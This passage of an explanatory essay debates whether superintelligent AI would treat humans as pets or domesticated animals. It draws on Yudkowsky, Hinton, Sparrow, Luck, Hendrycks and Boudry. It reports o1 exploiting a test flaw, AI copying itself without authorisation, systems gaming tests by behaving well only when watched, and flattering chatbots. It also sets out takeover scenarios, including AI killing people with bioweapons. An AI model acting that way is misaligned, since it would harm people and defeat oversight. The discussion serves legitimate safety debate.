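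Unlike other animals, humans can make agreements, but an agreement protects them only while the other side has a reason to keep it. A critic in the same discussion replied that AI systems indifferent to humans could agree among themselves to take everything humans own, and that humans would have less to offer them over time. The proposed rule might also protect only other AI, since no AI would expect to become human.

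Hunter-gatherers are a less comforting example than Barnett intended. They once lived on nearly all the inhabited land on Earth. Farmers and states took most of it because they wanted it, whether or not the hunter-gatherers threatened anyone, and the hunter-gatherers' weakness made it easier to take.

### The price of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky was answering people who say that the solar system is so large that a superintelligent AI would have no use for Earth. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture all its energy. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. The Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun about 150 billion, so the fraction of sunlight that reaches it is:

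(6.4 million / 150 billion)² / 4 ≈ 0.00000000045

That fraction is tiny but not zero. Yudkowsky compares it with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. Likewise, an AI with no interest in anything living on Earth would have no reason to give up that fraction just because it could.

Yudkowsky argues that commercial pressure would lead an AI to seek every last bit of sunlight, because a company whose AI settled for one solar panel in the woods would call it a failure and build another AI. He also describes a test in which the computer that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the target and made it output the secret. This shows persistence in finishing a task, but it is weak evidence that the same system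 would go on gathering resources afterward. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore needs something like Mohseni's insatiable goals.

Barnett and Yudkowsky are partly arguing about different motives. Barnett is right that a powerless humanity would pose little threat, so an AI would have less reason to attack it. Yudkowsky argues that people use resources even if they are harmless. But people already have the sunlight they use, so an AI would have to act to take it, and that might take more effort than the sunlight was worth.

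The size of the Sun is also little help at first, because the calculation is for an AI that can already build on the scale of the solar system. Before then, nearly all the energy, metal and factories it could reach would be on Earth, and humans would be using much of them. An AI might gain most from taking human resources early on, when people could also resist most effectively.

### Humans compared with rats

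Rats survive in cities because removing them all is more trouble than putting up with them. People would be much easier to remove in several respects.

| | Brown rat | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Usual age at first breeding | 2 to 3 months | Late teens or older |
| Length of pregnancy | About 3 weeks | About 9 months |
| Young at a time | About 8 | Usually 1 |
| Where they live | Burrows, drains and walls | Lit and heated buildings |
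| How they get food | Mostly from human waste | Mostly from large, visible farms |

Rats often recover from a poisoning campaign within about a year. If a disaster killed nine in ten people, the population would take about 116 years to recover at 2 percent growth a year, which is close to the fastest it has ever grown. Humans would also be easier to find than rats, because most people carry phones that report their location. Rat poison endangers other animals, but a disease that killed humans would not harm computers, so an AI would need some other reason for restraint, such as concern for living things.

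In other respects people would be far harder to remove. They can work out what is happening, warn one another, hide on purpose and attack power lines or data centres. A campaign against them would be a war, and an AI that still relied on human-built infrastructure might lose a great deal. But the ability to do damage also makes people a threat. Mohseni advises humans to keep that ability as leverage, while Barnett expects AI to leave people alone because they will have lost the power to interfere. Each may be right at a different time, since people may be safest while they can do serious damage or once they can do almost none, and in most danger in between.

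A superior AI would also have options short of killing everyone. Cities that can't get rid of rats limit the animals' food and shelter, and an AI could similarly confine people to land it didn't want. People might be fairly secure there until the AI found a use for the land.

People would also need something to live on. Rats can live on what humans throw away because they eat much the same food. An AI's leftovers would be waste heat and old hardware, and it would not itself need crops or breathable air. When cars replaced horses, city sparrows lost the spilled oats they had lived on. An AI could similarly make the world unlivable for people by changing it for its own purposes, without attacking them.

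## Could humans be kept as pets by AI, and would it be good?

An AI that had no use for human labour might still keep people because it was fond of them, as people in rich countries keep dogs and cats. Some well-known people in computing have said this is the most humans could hope for, though they disagree about whether to welcome it.

### Minsky, Wozniak, Musk and Tegmark

The best-known remark comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said of computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach (1970) quoted him in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach suggested that a computer running a country's economy or nuclear defences might come to rate its own efficiency above its duty to people. Minsky said that humans might never get control back from computers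 and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it.

In the article, this is a warning. Minsky compared switching off such a computer to cutting off a country's food supply, and he wanted the problem of control solved before anyone put computers in charge of essential systems. He may not have used these exact words. Darrach also quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. According to Daniel Crevier's history of the field, *AI* (1993), Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him on that prediction. It is unclear whether he also disowned the sentence about pets.

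Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, was more cheerful in 2015. The Guardian reported him as saying that very intelligent machines would know they had to preserve nature, including humans, and that people would want to be "the family pet". He said he had started feeding his own dog steak, on the principle of treating others as he would like to be treated.

In the same year, Elon Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that humans would be like a pet Labrador if they were lucky. In 2016 he said he did not love the idea of being a house cat, and proposed connecting human brains to computers so that people could keep up with AI.

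The physicist Max Tegmark describes a dozen possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017). In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, but they feel like zoo animals and are unhappy with their fate. In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, an AI also runs everything, but most people are glad that it does. The AI has the same control in both scenarios, which differ in how it treats people and how they feel about it.

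### Would an AI want to keep people?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks weaker creatures can gain a surprising amount from stronger ones. In *The canine model of AGI*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he treats humans as the superintelligence and says babies and dogs already manipulate them. Dogs get toys, meat and advanced surgery without having planned for it, because people supported the breeding of friendly dogs and tended to kill the nasty ones or keep them away from children.

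Cowen's post is about AI winning human affection. He expects people to recommend the chatbots that please them most, which would help those chatbots spread and benefit both sides. His examples of dogs and babies are less reassuring if the roles are reversed and humans are the pets. Dogs became likeable to people over many generations of selection, but humans have not evolved to be likeable to AI. Parents evolved to care for their babies, who did nothing to earn that care. In both cases the stronger party could already feel affection, which an AI might not be able to do.

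Yudkowsky and Soares argue that affection for humans would have to be part of what the AI wanted. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on their book's website, they answer people who expect an AI to keep humans for some quality it values. Musk's company xAI, for example, planned to build an AI that cared about truth and curiosity, hoping it would value humans for producing truths and inspiring curiosity.

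Yudkowsky and Soares test this reasoning on an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and humans make very symmetrical car wheels. But the AI could rearrange the atoms in human bodies into something more symmetrical, or build factories that made symmetrical objects faster than humans do. Even if it needed humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using as few resources as possible. Farmers who wanted eggs kept hens in much the same way. They point out that the pressure to treat hens better came from people who cared about the hens themselves.

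Few owners would replace an ageing dog with a more entertaining one, because they care about that particular dog. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since they say an AI would need that kind of concern. So the disagreement is about how likely an AI is to have it. Developers train AI on human writing and try to make it considerate, which should improve the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that kind behaviour in training reveals little about what an AI would do once it could reshape the world. That is a reason to doubt the evidence from today's chatbots, but it doesn't show that their kindness would disappear.

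### How an owner changes a pet

An AI that wanted humans around might not want them as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a conservationist who wants to preserve nature but, given the power, would remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people would want other things too, and might alter people to suit those other wants. This is a problem for Wozniak's hope, because even an AI that valued humans as part of nature could think of ways to improve them.

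They describe several ways an AI's small amount of concern for humans could go wrong. The AI might hold humanity to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change but steer them towards its own odd preferences. It might grant every wish within some energy limit, with no safeguards, until someone wished for everyone to die. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, since they expect an AI would probably not care about humans even this much.

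The scenario AI 2027, which the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, includes a more extreme case. In one of its two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and drones hunt down the survivors. AI later engineers human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit all day in office-like settings, reading about what is going on and excitedly approving of it.

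These creatures are replacements for humans, since nobody in the story survives to be altered. The AI stores scans of many victims' brains, but the creatures exist because their approval satisfies some of its drives. Those drives could plausibly be left over from training that rewarded human approval. An AI that still wanted approval would not need to get it from real humans, just as an owner who wants a small, affectionate dog does not need a wolf.

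The history of dogs suggests that an AI takeover would pose different dangers to the people alive at the time and to their descendants. Owners rarely want to exchange a dog they love, but breeders produced flat-faced dogs by choosing which animals had puppies. An AI fond of particular people might leave them much as they were but decide who had children, producing very different humans within a few centuries. It might also find a faster method than breeding.

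### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton developed his comparison with mothers and babies at a conference in August 2025, saying that people need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*). Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects any intelligent AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He therefore doubts that humans can stay in charge by force, and wants developers to build AI that cares about people.

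Hinton thinks this care could last because most AI mothers would not want to lose it. An agent generally judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. A mother would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to her child, because she would see that the child would suffer. An AI that cared about people would have the same reason to keep caring about them. The argument explains why care might persist, but it doesn't show how to create it, and it applies equally to an AI that starts out caring about something else. Hinton also said "most of them", which leaves open what the others would do.

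The arrangement he wants differs from pet-keeping in several ways.

| | Pet dog | Baby | People with an AI mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the care | The owner's fondness, helped by the breeding of dogs | The parent's evolution | The AI's design |
| Effect of a cry for help | The owner may respond | Most parents find it hard to ignore | Depends on the design |
| Outside protection | Other people and the law | Other people and the law | Perhaps other AIs |
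| End of dependence | Usually never | Usually in adulthood | Unclear |

Hinton's comparison has no equivalent of a child growing up. Unless the AI helped people become its equals, or at least able to live without it, they would stay babies permanently, which is close to being pets.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's proposal and told CNN that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Her objection would apply even if Hinton's motherly AI worked perfectly, because it concerns the position people would be in.

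### Good compared with what?

A lecture at Gresham College describes the appeal of being kept as a pet. The speaker's two dogs have good food without hunting, healthcare without paying, affection and a secure home. In return they have given up a wolf's freedom to roam and take risks.

Whether a similar bargain would be good for humans depends on the alternatives. The forum post *If you're not supposed to end up as a pet* considers a world where people can build an AI that cares enough to keep humans as pets, but not one that cares more. The post expresses doubt that human values rule out being a pet in that case. Humans never had a chance to evolve an aversion to being an AI's pet, so any objection would have to come from their experience with more powerful humans.

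The philosopher Robert Sparrow notes, though, that many women and many employees know what it is like to live under someone who can interfere with them on a whim. They have to anticipate what that person wants and avoid causing displeasure. He grants that people might have reason to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. But he mainly compares being a pet with living in a world where nobody builds a superintelligent AI, and by that comparison he thinks even the kindest owner would be a disaster.

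### Sparrow's argument from freedom

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which is unrelated to the American party. Pettit thinks people are free only if nobody has the power to stop them at will from doing what they want. The more familiar view, which philosophers call negative liberty, requires only that nobody actually stops them. On Pettit's view, a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose can go where it likes but isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment.

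Pettit calls this condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It can interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference affects choices that the other is in a position to make.

Most of the disagreement is about the second condition. In Pettit's sense, interference is arbitrary if the stronger party can interfere at will and nothing forces it to respect the interests of those affected, as they see them. A tax collector in a well-run democracy interferes with people but does not dominate them, because citizens can challenge the tax and vote out the government. The rider dominates the horse even when both want to go the same way.

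Sparrow's argument then runs as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. To be free, they must not be under the power of anyone who can interfere in their choices arbitrarily.
3. A superintelligent AI would have that power over them, even if it was kind.
4. So people should not want such an AI to exist, even if it was kind.

The obvious objection to premise 3 is that a friendly AI's power might not seem arbitrary, since it would interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow answers that a dictator who does only what is good for the citizens is still a dictator. The citizens' freedom would last only as long as the dictator allowed it.

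Perhaps the AI could ask people what they wanted and then do it, like a civil service. Sparrow agrees that this would be better, but says a government's power is acceptable only if it listens to citizens and they can stop it when it fails to persuade them, if necessary by overthrowing it. Writers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If they are right, people could not overrule the AI, even if it listened to them.

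This is also where the argument is most limited, because it applies only to a superior AI that is a dominant agent. If people could reliably switch an AI off or replace it, its intelligence alone would not give it power over them, and premise 3 would be false.

### Looking an AI in the eye

Pettit's "eyeball test" is a quick way to recognise domination. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer, because each knows the other has no arbitrary power over them. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test beside a superintelligent AI. They would have good reason to try to please it, as dogs please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

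The test assumes that people can usually tell whether someone dominates them. This is fair for an employee and a boss, but not when the dominant party can change what the other feels. Many dogs gaze at their owners without any sign of fear, partly because people have bred them for friendliness. The approving creatures in *AI 2027* would pass the test easily if it measured only feelings. Tegmark describes a "protector god", an AI that preserves people's feeling of being in control and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People in that future would look one another in the eye as equals, unaware that an AI had power over them all.

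A person who fails the eyeball test beside an AI therefore has some evidence of being dominated, but passing it would prove little. Tegmark's hidden AI dominates people as much as the zookeeper does, by Pettit's three conditions. Anyone who thinks people under the hidden AI have lost nothing important has a reason to reject Pettit's account of freedom, or at least to doubt that freedom in his sense matters so much.

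### Luck's comparison with God

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) begins by arguing that if the best superintelligence can offer is life as a pet, and that life is bad, people can decide against building it without estimating any probabilities. It compares the decision to boarding a plane. Most people board knowing that the plane could crash, because the flight will probably go well. But nobody should board if even the best outcome is a hijacking that ends safely after several traumatic days, whatever the odds of a crash.

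Luck then replaces the AI in Sparrow's argument with God. This God need only match the friendly AI in power, knowledge and goodness, and might never intervene in the world. But God could still interfere in human choices, and people could not control or overthrow God, and could hardly look God in the eye as equals. If Sparrow's reasoning is right, people should hope that no God exists, however good.

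Sparrow had also suggested that something designed so that it could never want to harm people might not count as a genuine agent. Luck doubts this, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks that makes them less of an agent. A perfectly good God could not want anything immoral either.

The comparison challenges only people who would like God to exist, and some would not. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God. The two cases also differ, because humans can choose whether to build AI but not whether God exists. And God is good by definition in this argument, whereas people would have to judge an AI's goodness from its behaviour. So someone could be happy to live under a perfect being and still refuse to create a powerful one that only seemed perfect.

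### Whether the lost freedom matters

Luck revises premise 1, that people should want to be free, rather than denying that a friendly AI would dominate people. The revision rests on two imagined futures. In both, a friendly AI gives humanity technologies that make people decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligent AI or is close to having one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when that is right, and it stops the attack.

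Luck considers the second future better, even though the AI there dominates people, and concludes from this that people should want "optimal" freedom rather than the greatest possible freedom. Luck's ideal dominator would leave people as free as it could while still being able to step in when it should, and would count the loss of freedom as a drawback. Luck thinks outsiders should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not interfere with a parent who scolds a little too harshly.

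Luck uses the example of parents and children for support. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would also remove the care and intimacy children need. But children need their parents to have this power because they cannot yet look after themselves, which is not true of adults. Luck accepts this difference and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

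A defender of Pettit could reply that stopping an atrocity does not usually require a dominator. Police can stop a violent parent and still answer to courts and voters. The reply is weaker against Luck's imagined futures, because there the voters are planning the attack, and any authority they controlled would let them go ahead. But the example depends on nobody else being able to stop humanity. If the aliens could defend themselves, or several AIs could check one another, people might not need a master to prevent the attack.

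Luck concludes only that the loss of freedom would not make a friendly superintelligent AI bad, provided that the AI was the right kind of agent to limit people's freedom. Luck is not confident that it would be. Much of Sparrow's practical advice therefore still applies, because people deciding whether to build such an AI could not be sure of getting the right kind.

### An owner who cannot change their mind

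Part of what is wrong with depending on a kind owner is that the kindness might end. If an AI has a chance *p* of turning against people in any year, and the chance does not change, then:

chance that it is still kind after *t* years = (1 − *p*)^*t*

Even if *p* is only 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance that the AI is still kind after 1,000 years is about 37 percent. This risk would disappear if the AI could never change its mind. Sparrow says a pet would be free only if its owner were unable to want to harm it. If the owner merely never wanted to, the pet would still be unfree, because the owner could harm it if they wanted to.

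That concession seems too generous by Pettit's own standard. An owner might be incapable of wanting anything but the best for a dog, yet be convinced that dogs are happiest indoors. The dog is safe from cruelty, but the owner still decides every day whether it goes out, and the dog cannot overrule the decision. Pettit counts such paternalism as domination. An owner with fixed views would also never learn from the dog's misery. Sparrow sees the same danger in locking an AI's motives in place, because the AI's idea of what people need could be wrong or become outdated.

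For Luck, whether this would be good depends entirely on what the AI owner is permanently committed to. An AI that could never act against human interests would fail in the first of the imagined futures. Luck would want the AI to be permanently committed to doing right but still able to change its view of what is right in a particular case. The people living under it would have no way to enforce either condition.

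### A pet that can leave

A cat with a flap in the door and a neighbour who would gladly feed it can move next door if its owner treats it badly. Its owner has less power over it than the owner of a locked-up cat, and has a reason to be kind that does not depend on affection. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues similarly in *Exit Left* (2017) that a realistic chance to leave a bad employer or a bad marriage protects people from domination.

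A cat flap gives a cat little protection if the owner can lock it. By Pettit's account, a cat that can leave only while its owner permits it is still under the owner's control, like a horse on a loose rein. People living beside a superior AI would need somewhere to go that the AI could not reach, or at least another AI able to defend them. Moving to another AI might get them better treatment, but they would still be under a superior's power unless both AIs had to compete for them and neither could stop them from leaving.

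Luck's ideal AI would sometimes have to prevent people from leaving, because it could not stop the people planning to attack the aliens if they could escape its control that way. A right to leave that no AI could override would satisfy Sparrow better than any promise of kindness, but it would take away the power that Luck thinks people should want a good AI to have.

Being free to leave helps an animal only if it can live elsewhere. The dingoes that Aboriginal people raised could return to the bush, but a pug could not live there. If an AI bred or edited people to be good company, or did everything for them for several generations, they could lose the ability to live without it, even if it never tried to stop them from leaving.

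## Are humans breeding AI, or is AI taming humans?

Step 4 of the argument from domestication is that humans would be to a superior AI what some animals now are to humans. The roles are now closer to the reverse. People decide which AI systems to build, copy, sell and switch off, and they mostly keep the ones that serve them well. If that continued no matter how capable AI became, step 4 would be false, because AI would be living under human dominance.

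### Kennels and markets

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks does not expect it to continue. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he points out that evolution can act on any population, living or not, whose members differ, pass on their features, and spread at different rates because of those features. AI systems meet all three conditions. He argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish systems, meaning ones that gain influence with little regard for people.

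Hendrycks compares, for example, an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so the company using it will tend to do better. Oversight weakens for a similar reason. Checking an AI's work costs money, so people check carefully at first but stop after months without a mistake. Even if some developers build AI that cares about people, Hendrycks thinks less scrupulous systems will outcompete it.

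In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the three conditions, but reply that dogs do too. In the wild, an animal that grabs food and fights off rivals usually leaves more offspring. Owners, however, often kill a dog that attacks people, or keep it from breeding. Both processes count as evolution by Hendrycks's definition, yet they favour opposite temperaments. Boudry and Friederich think that which temperament is favoured depends on who controls reproduction. People developed and released both GPT-4 and GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing GPT-5 by copying itself with small changes and competing with other models in the wild.

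"Domesticated" in this sense does not mean safe. An army that kept only the AI best at killing would have domesticated it, just as breeders have produced dangerously aggressive dogs.

Boudry and Friederich use older technologies to argue that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

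The airline example works because the customers bear the harm and can see it. In the case Hendrycks describes, an AI quietly breaks the law, its owner gains, and somebody else is harmed. Regulators could punish the owner, but Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has so many uses and could fail in so many ways.

### Selected to please

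Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further, arguing that today's AI has no drives of its own. Living things die unless they keep finding food and avoiding harm, so natural selection gave them an urge to survive and gave many social animals an urge to dominate. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has no such history. Data centre staff keep it powered, and if the power failed it would simply stop. Users choose AI for its usefulness, and Heylighen thinks this favours systems that are submissive, even to the point of flattery.

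Heylighen also rejects the argument, which Hinton accepts and Boudry and Friederich leave aside, that a capable AI will seek survival and control as a means to almost any other goal. He argues that finding the best way to reach a goal in the real world would require comparing more possibilities than any computer could handle. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could calculate perfect plans, but an AI wouldn't need a perfect plan to notice that it can't finish a task once somebody switches it off.

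AI may also be less passive than Heylighen describes. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels cite a 2026 finding that AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Because some systems can copy themselves, human control over AI's reproduction now depends on keeping AI contained. The finding doesn't show that the systems wanted to survive.

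### What AI inherits

The comparison with breeding is closer in some respects than in others.

| | Dog breeding | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Genes from two parents | Copied software and learned settings, plus ideas borrowed from rivals |
| Variation | Mostly chance | Mostly deliberate changes, plus trial and error |
| Selection | Breeders choose which dogs mate | Developers, companies and customers choose what to keep |
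| Learned behaviour | Puppies do not inherit it | Copies keep it |

The last row matters most for tameness. During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal settings so that answers people approve of become more likely. This is more like teaching one dog than breeding many. People who tame an elephant have to start again with its calf, but every copy of a trained model keeps the training. AI could change much faster than any animal because it can inherit acquired traits and designers can improve it without waiting for a lucky mutation. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming" in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

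Müller and his co-authors object that AI has no single breeder. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. That seems right, but one bad breeder can do more harm with software, because a dangerous program can spread around the world while a vicious dog can bite only the people near it.

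Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that developers select AI for intelligence, and superior intelligence let humans control other species. Farmers, by contrast, selected for traits such as milk and fur, which did not affect their control over the animals. Boudry answers that chess programs far outplay any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas companies now want AI that can act in the world with little supervision.

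### Tame, or good at passing the test

The researchers who bred Siberian foxes for tameness judged each pup by its reaction to a human hand. The pups could not have known that the calm ones would get to breed, but a capable AI might work out what its developers reward and behave that way only when it thought they were watching.

Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have a reason to hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so this story does not explain where those aims came from. They are right, but harmful aims could come from a mistake in training, and testing would then remove only the systems that revealed them.

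Suppose developers test 100 systems, ten of which have harmful aims. The tests expose eight of them, and discarding those eight reduces the harmful share from 10 percent to about 2 percent (2 out of 92). But the remaining two are the ones the tests can't detect, so repeating the same tests would not find them. In Lo and Zhao's model, harsh penalties similarly favoured AI that only appeared to help.

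A system can also pass without hiding anything. Müller and colleagues point out that developers have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks, the chance that 10,000 test tasks reveal nothing is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

The system would probably pass. If people then gave it a billion tasks, it would fail about 10,000 times.

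Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected for outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genes. That worked well enough for dogs, but dogs were never given control of banks or power grids, as AI might be. Boudry also denies that current models truly deceive anyone. In his view, they learned from human writing, which contains plenty of lies and threats, so they produce similar text when a situation calls for it, with no interests of their own at stake. He admits that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. A false statement from an AI can still lose someone money, even if the AI had nothing to gain.

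### If AI went feral

Both sides agree that AI evolving outside human control would be dangerous. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller and his co-authors call this the "ecosystem" scenario, in contrast to the "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction. For example, in a harmless computer simulation called Tierra, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites evolve among them without anyone designing them. The NESS (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation".

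Trying to wipe out such programs could make them harder to kill, because the survivors would be those best at evading control, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey.

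He also mentions an exception: humans drove several large Ice Age animals to extinction. He does not think it applies here, because those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas people would have domesticated AI on their side. People's safety would then depend on their own AI being both loyal and as capable as feral AI.

### Dependence without conquest

AI might change people even if it stayed obedient. Heylighen warns that a chatbot selected to please will confirm the beliefs of someone who is losing touch with reality, and cites reports of users who became psychotic or killed themselves after such conversations. This can happen without a plan, just as wheat changed how farmers lived without one.

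Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About*, an essay that opposes pausing AI, argues that "human domestication" is more likely than extinction. It compares AI with the motorways that American planners built through city neighbourhoods. The roads destroyed communities, but so many people now depend on them that removing them is difficult. AI could similarly gain so many users and powerful defenders that no government could get rid of it, even if it harmed a minority. The essay also argues that an AI that wanted to survive would be more likely to reward human allies than to kill everyone, since it would still need people to maintain its hardware.

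Such dependence would be domestication under some definitions but not others. Darwin denied that humans are domesticated, because nobody had controlled their breeding for long. He allowed one exception, which Del Savio and Mameli (2020) recount in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*. King Frederick William I of Prussia forced tall men into a special regiment and made tall women marry them, but the scheme was too small and brief to change the population. By Darwin's standard, an AI would have to control which people had children in order to domesticate them. The anthropologist Helen Leach uses a looser standard, adaptation to life in houses and settlements, by which humans are already domesticated. People could adapt to surroundings run by AI in the same way.

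Any genetic change would take a long time. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks expects everyday use of AI to affect which people have children, in ways that partly resemble domestication, according to an abstract in Neuroscience News. He thinks this could eventually weaken traits such as trust and the capacity for friendship, but he considers it a less immediate concern than AI's effects on people alive now. Under extremely strong selection, friendly foxes appeared by the sixth generation, and six human generations take about 160 years. Chatbots have been widely used for much less than one generation, so nobody could yet have measured a genetic effect.

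Some evidence suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it. The clinics changed in other ways too, so the AI may not explain all of the fall. These doctors could presumably recover their skill with practice, but a generation trained only with AI might never acquire it.

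### Parts of a new individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have suggested that humans and AI could become parts of a single evolving individual. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes their main precedent, in which two microbes joined to form the first complex cell. One of the microbes became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes.

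For this to happen, the combination of human and AI would have to reproduce as a unit and pass on the ways it differs from other such units. Dependence on AI would not be enough. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes a simple way this could happen. Suppose every child received an AI derived from those its parents had used. If some families' AI helped them raise more children, natural selection would act on people and their AI together.

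Humans and AI do not yet form a single evolutionary individual. Parents pass on phones and accounts, but Rainey regards today's language models as only influencing human evolution. The strongest current example in heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* is AI's influence on how people choose their partners. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* gives a reason to doubt that such a merger will happen, since people already depend heavily on their societies, yet societies do not reproduce as organisms do.

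Rainey calls the analysis speculative. He warns that if such a combination did form, humans would not necessarily control it just because they created AI. They could end up essential but subordinate, like mitochondria.

### Seeing it coming

People can discuss a future with AI before it arrives, and make laws and agreements while AI still depends on them. Wolves and aurochs could neither foresee their domestication nor negotiate over it. This is the clearest difference between step 4 and the human position today. Müller and his co-authors want all reproduction of AI to stay under central human control. Boudry thinks they exaggerate the danger, but still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

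Such a ban would need a clear test for when it applies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until somebody turns it into measurable limits. Rainey adds that people may not recognise a fundamental change in their relationship with AI, because AI first appears as a familiar tool.

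Foresight also does little good if nobody can risk acting on it. The companies Hendrycks describes may all see where competition is leading and still hand more decisions to AI, because any that held back would lose business to the rest. Caution can do harm too. Boudry points out that Denmark and other countries suspended a Covid vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although Covid itself caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

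Müller and colleagues say that before Covid, scientists knew the routes by which a new disease could pass from animals to people, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had foreseen all of them, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI would cause trouble. On either view, a general warning was available before the pandemic but was not enough to prevent it.

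People may also have limited time to act on a warning about AI. A town can refuse a motorway fairly easily before construction starts, but much less easily once its jobs and homes depend on the road. Similarly, people can still refuse to give an AI control of a power grid. If they give it control and wait until nobody remembers how to run the grid without it, they may foresee the danger but have no safe way to switch the AI off.
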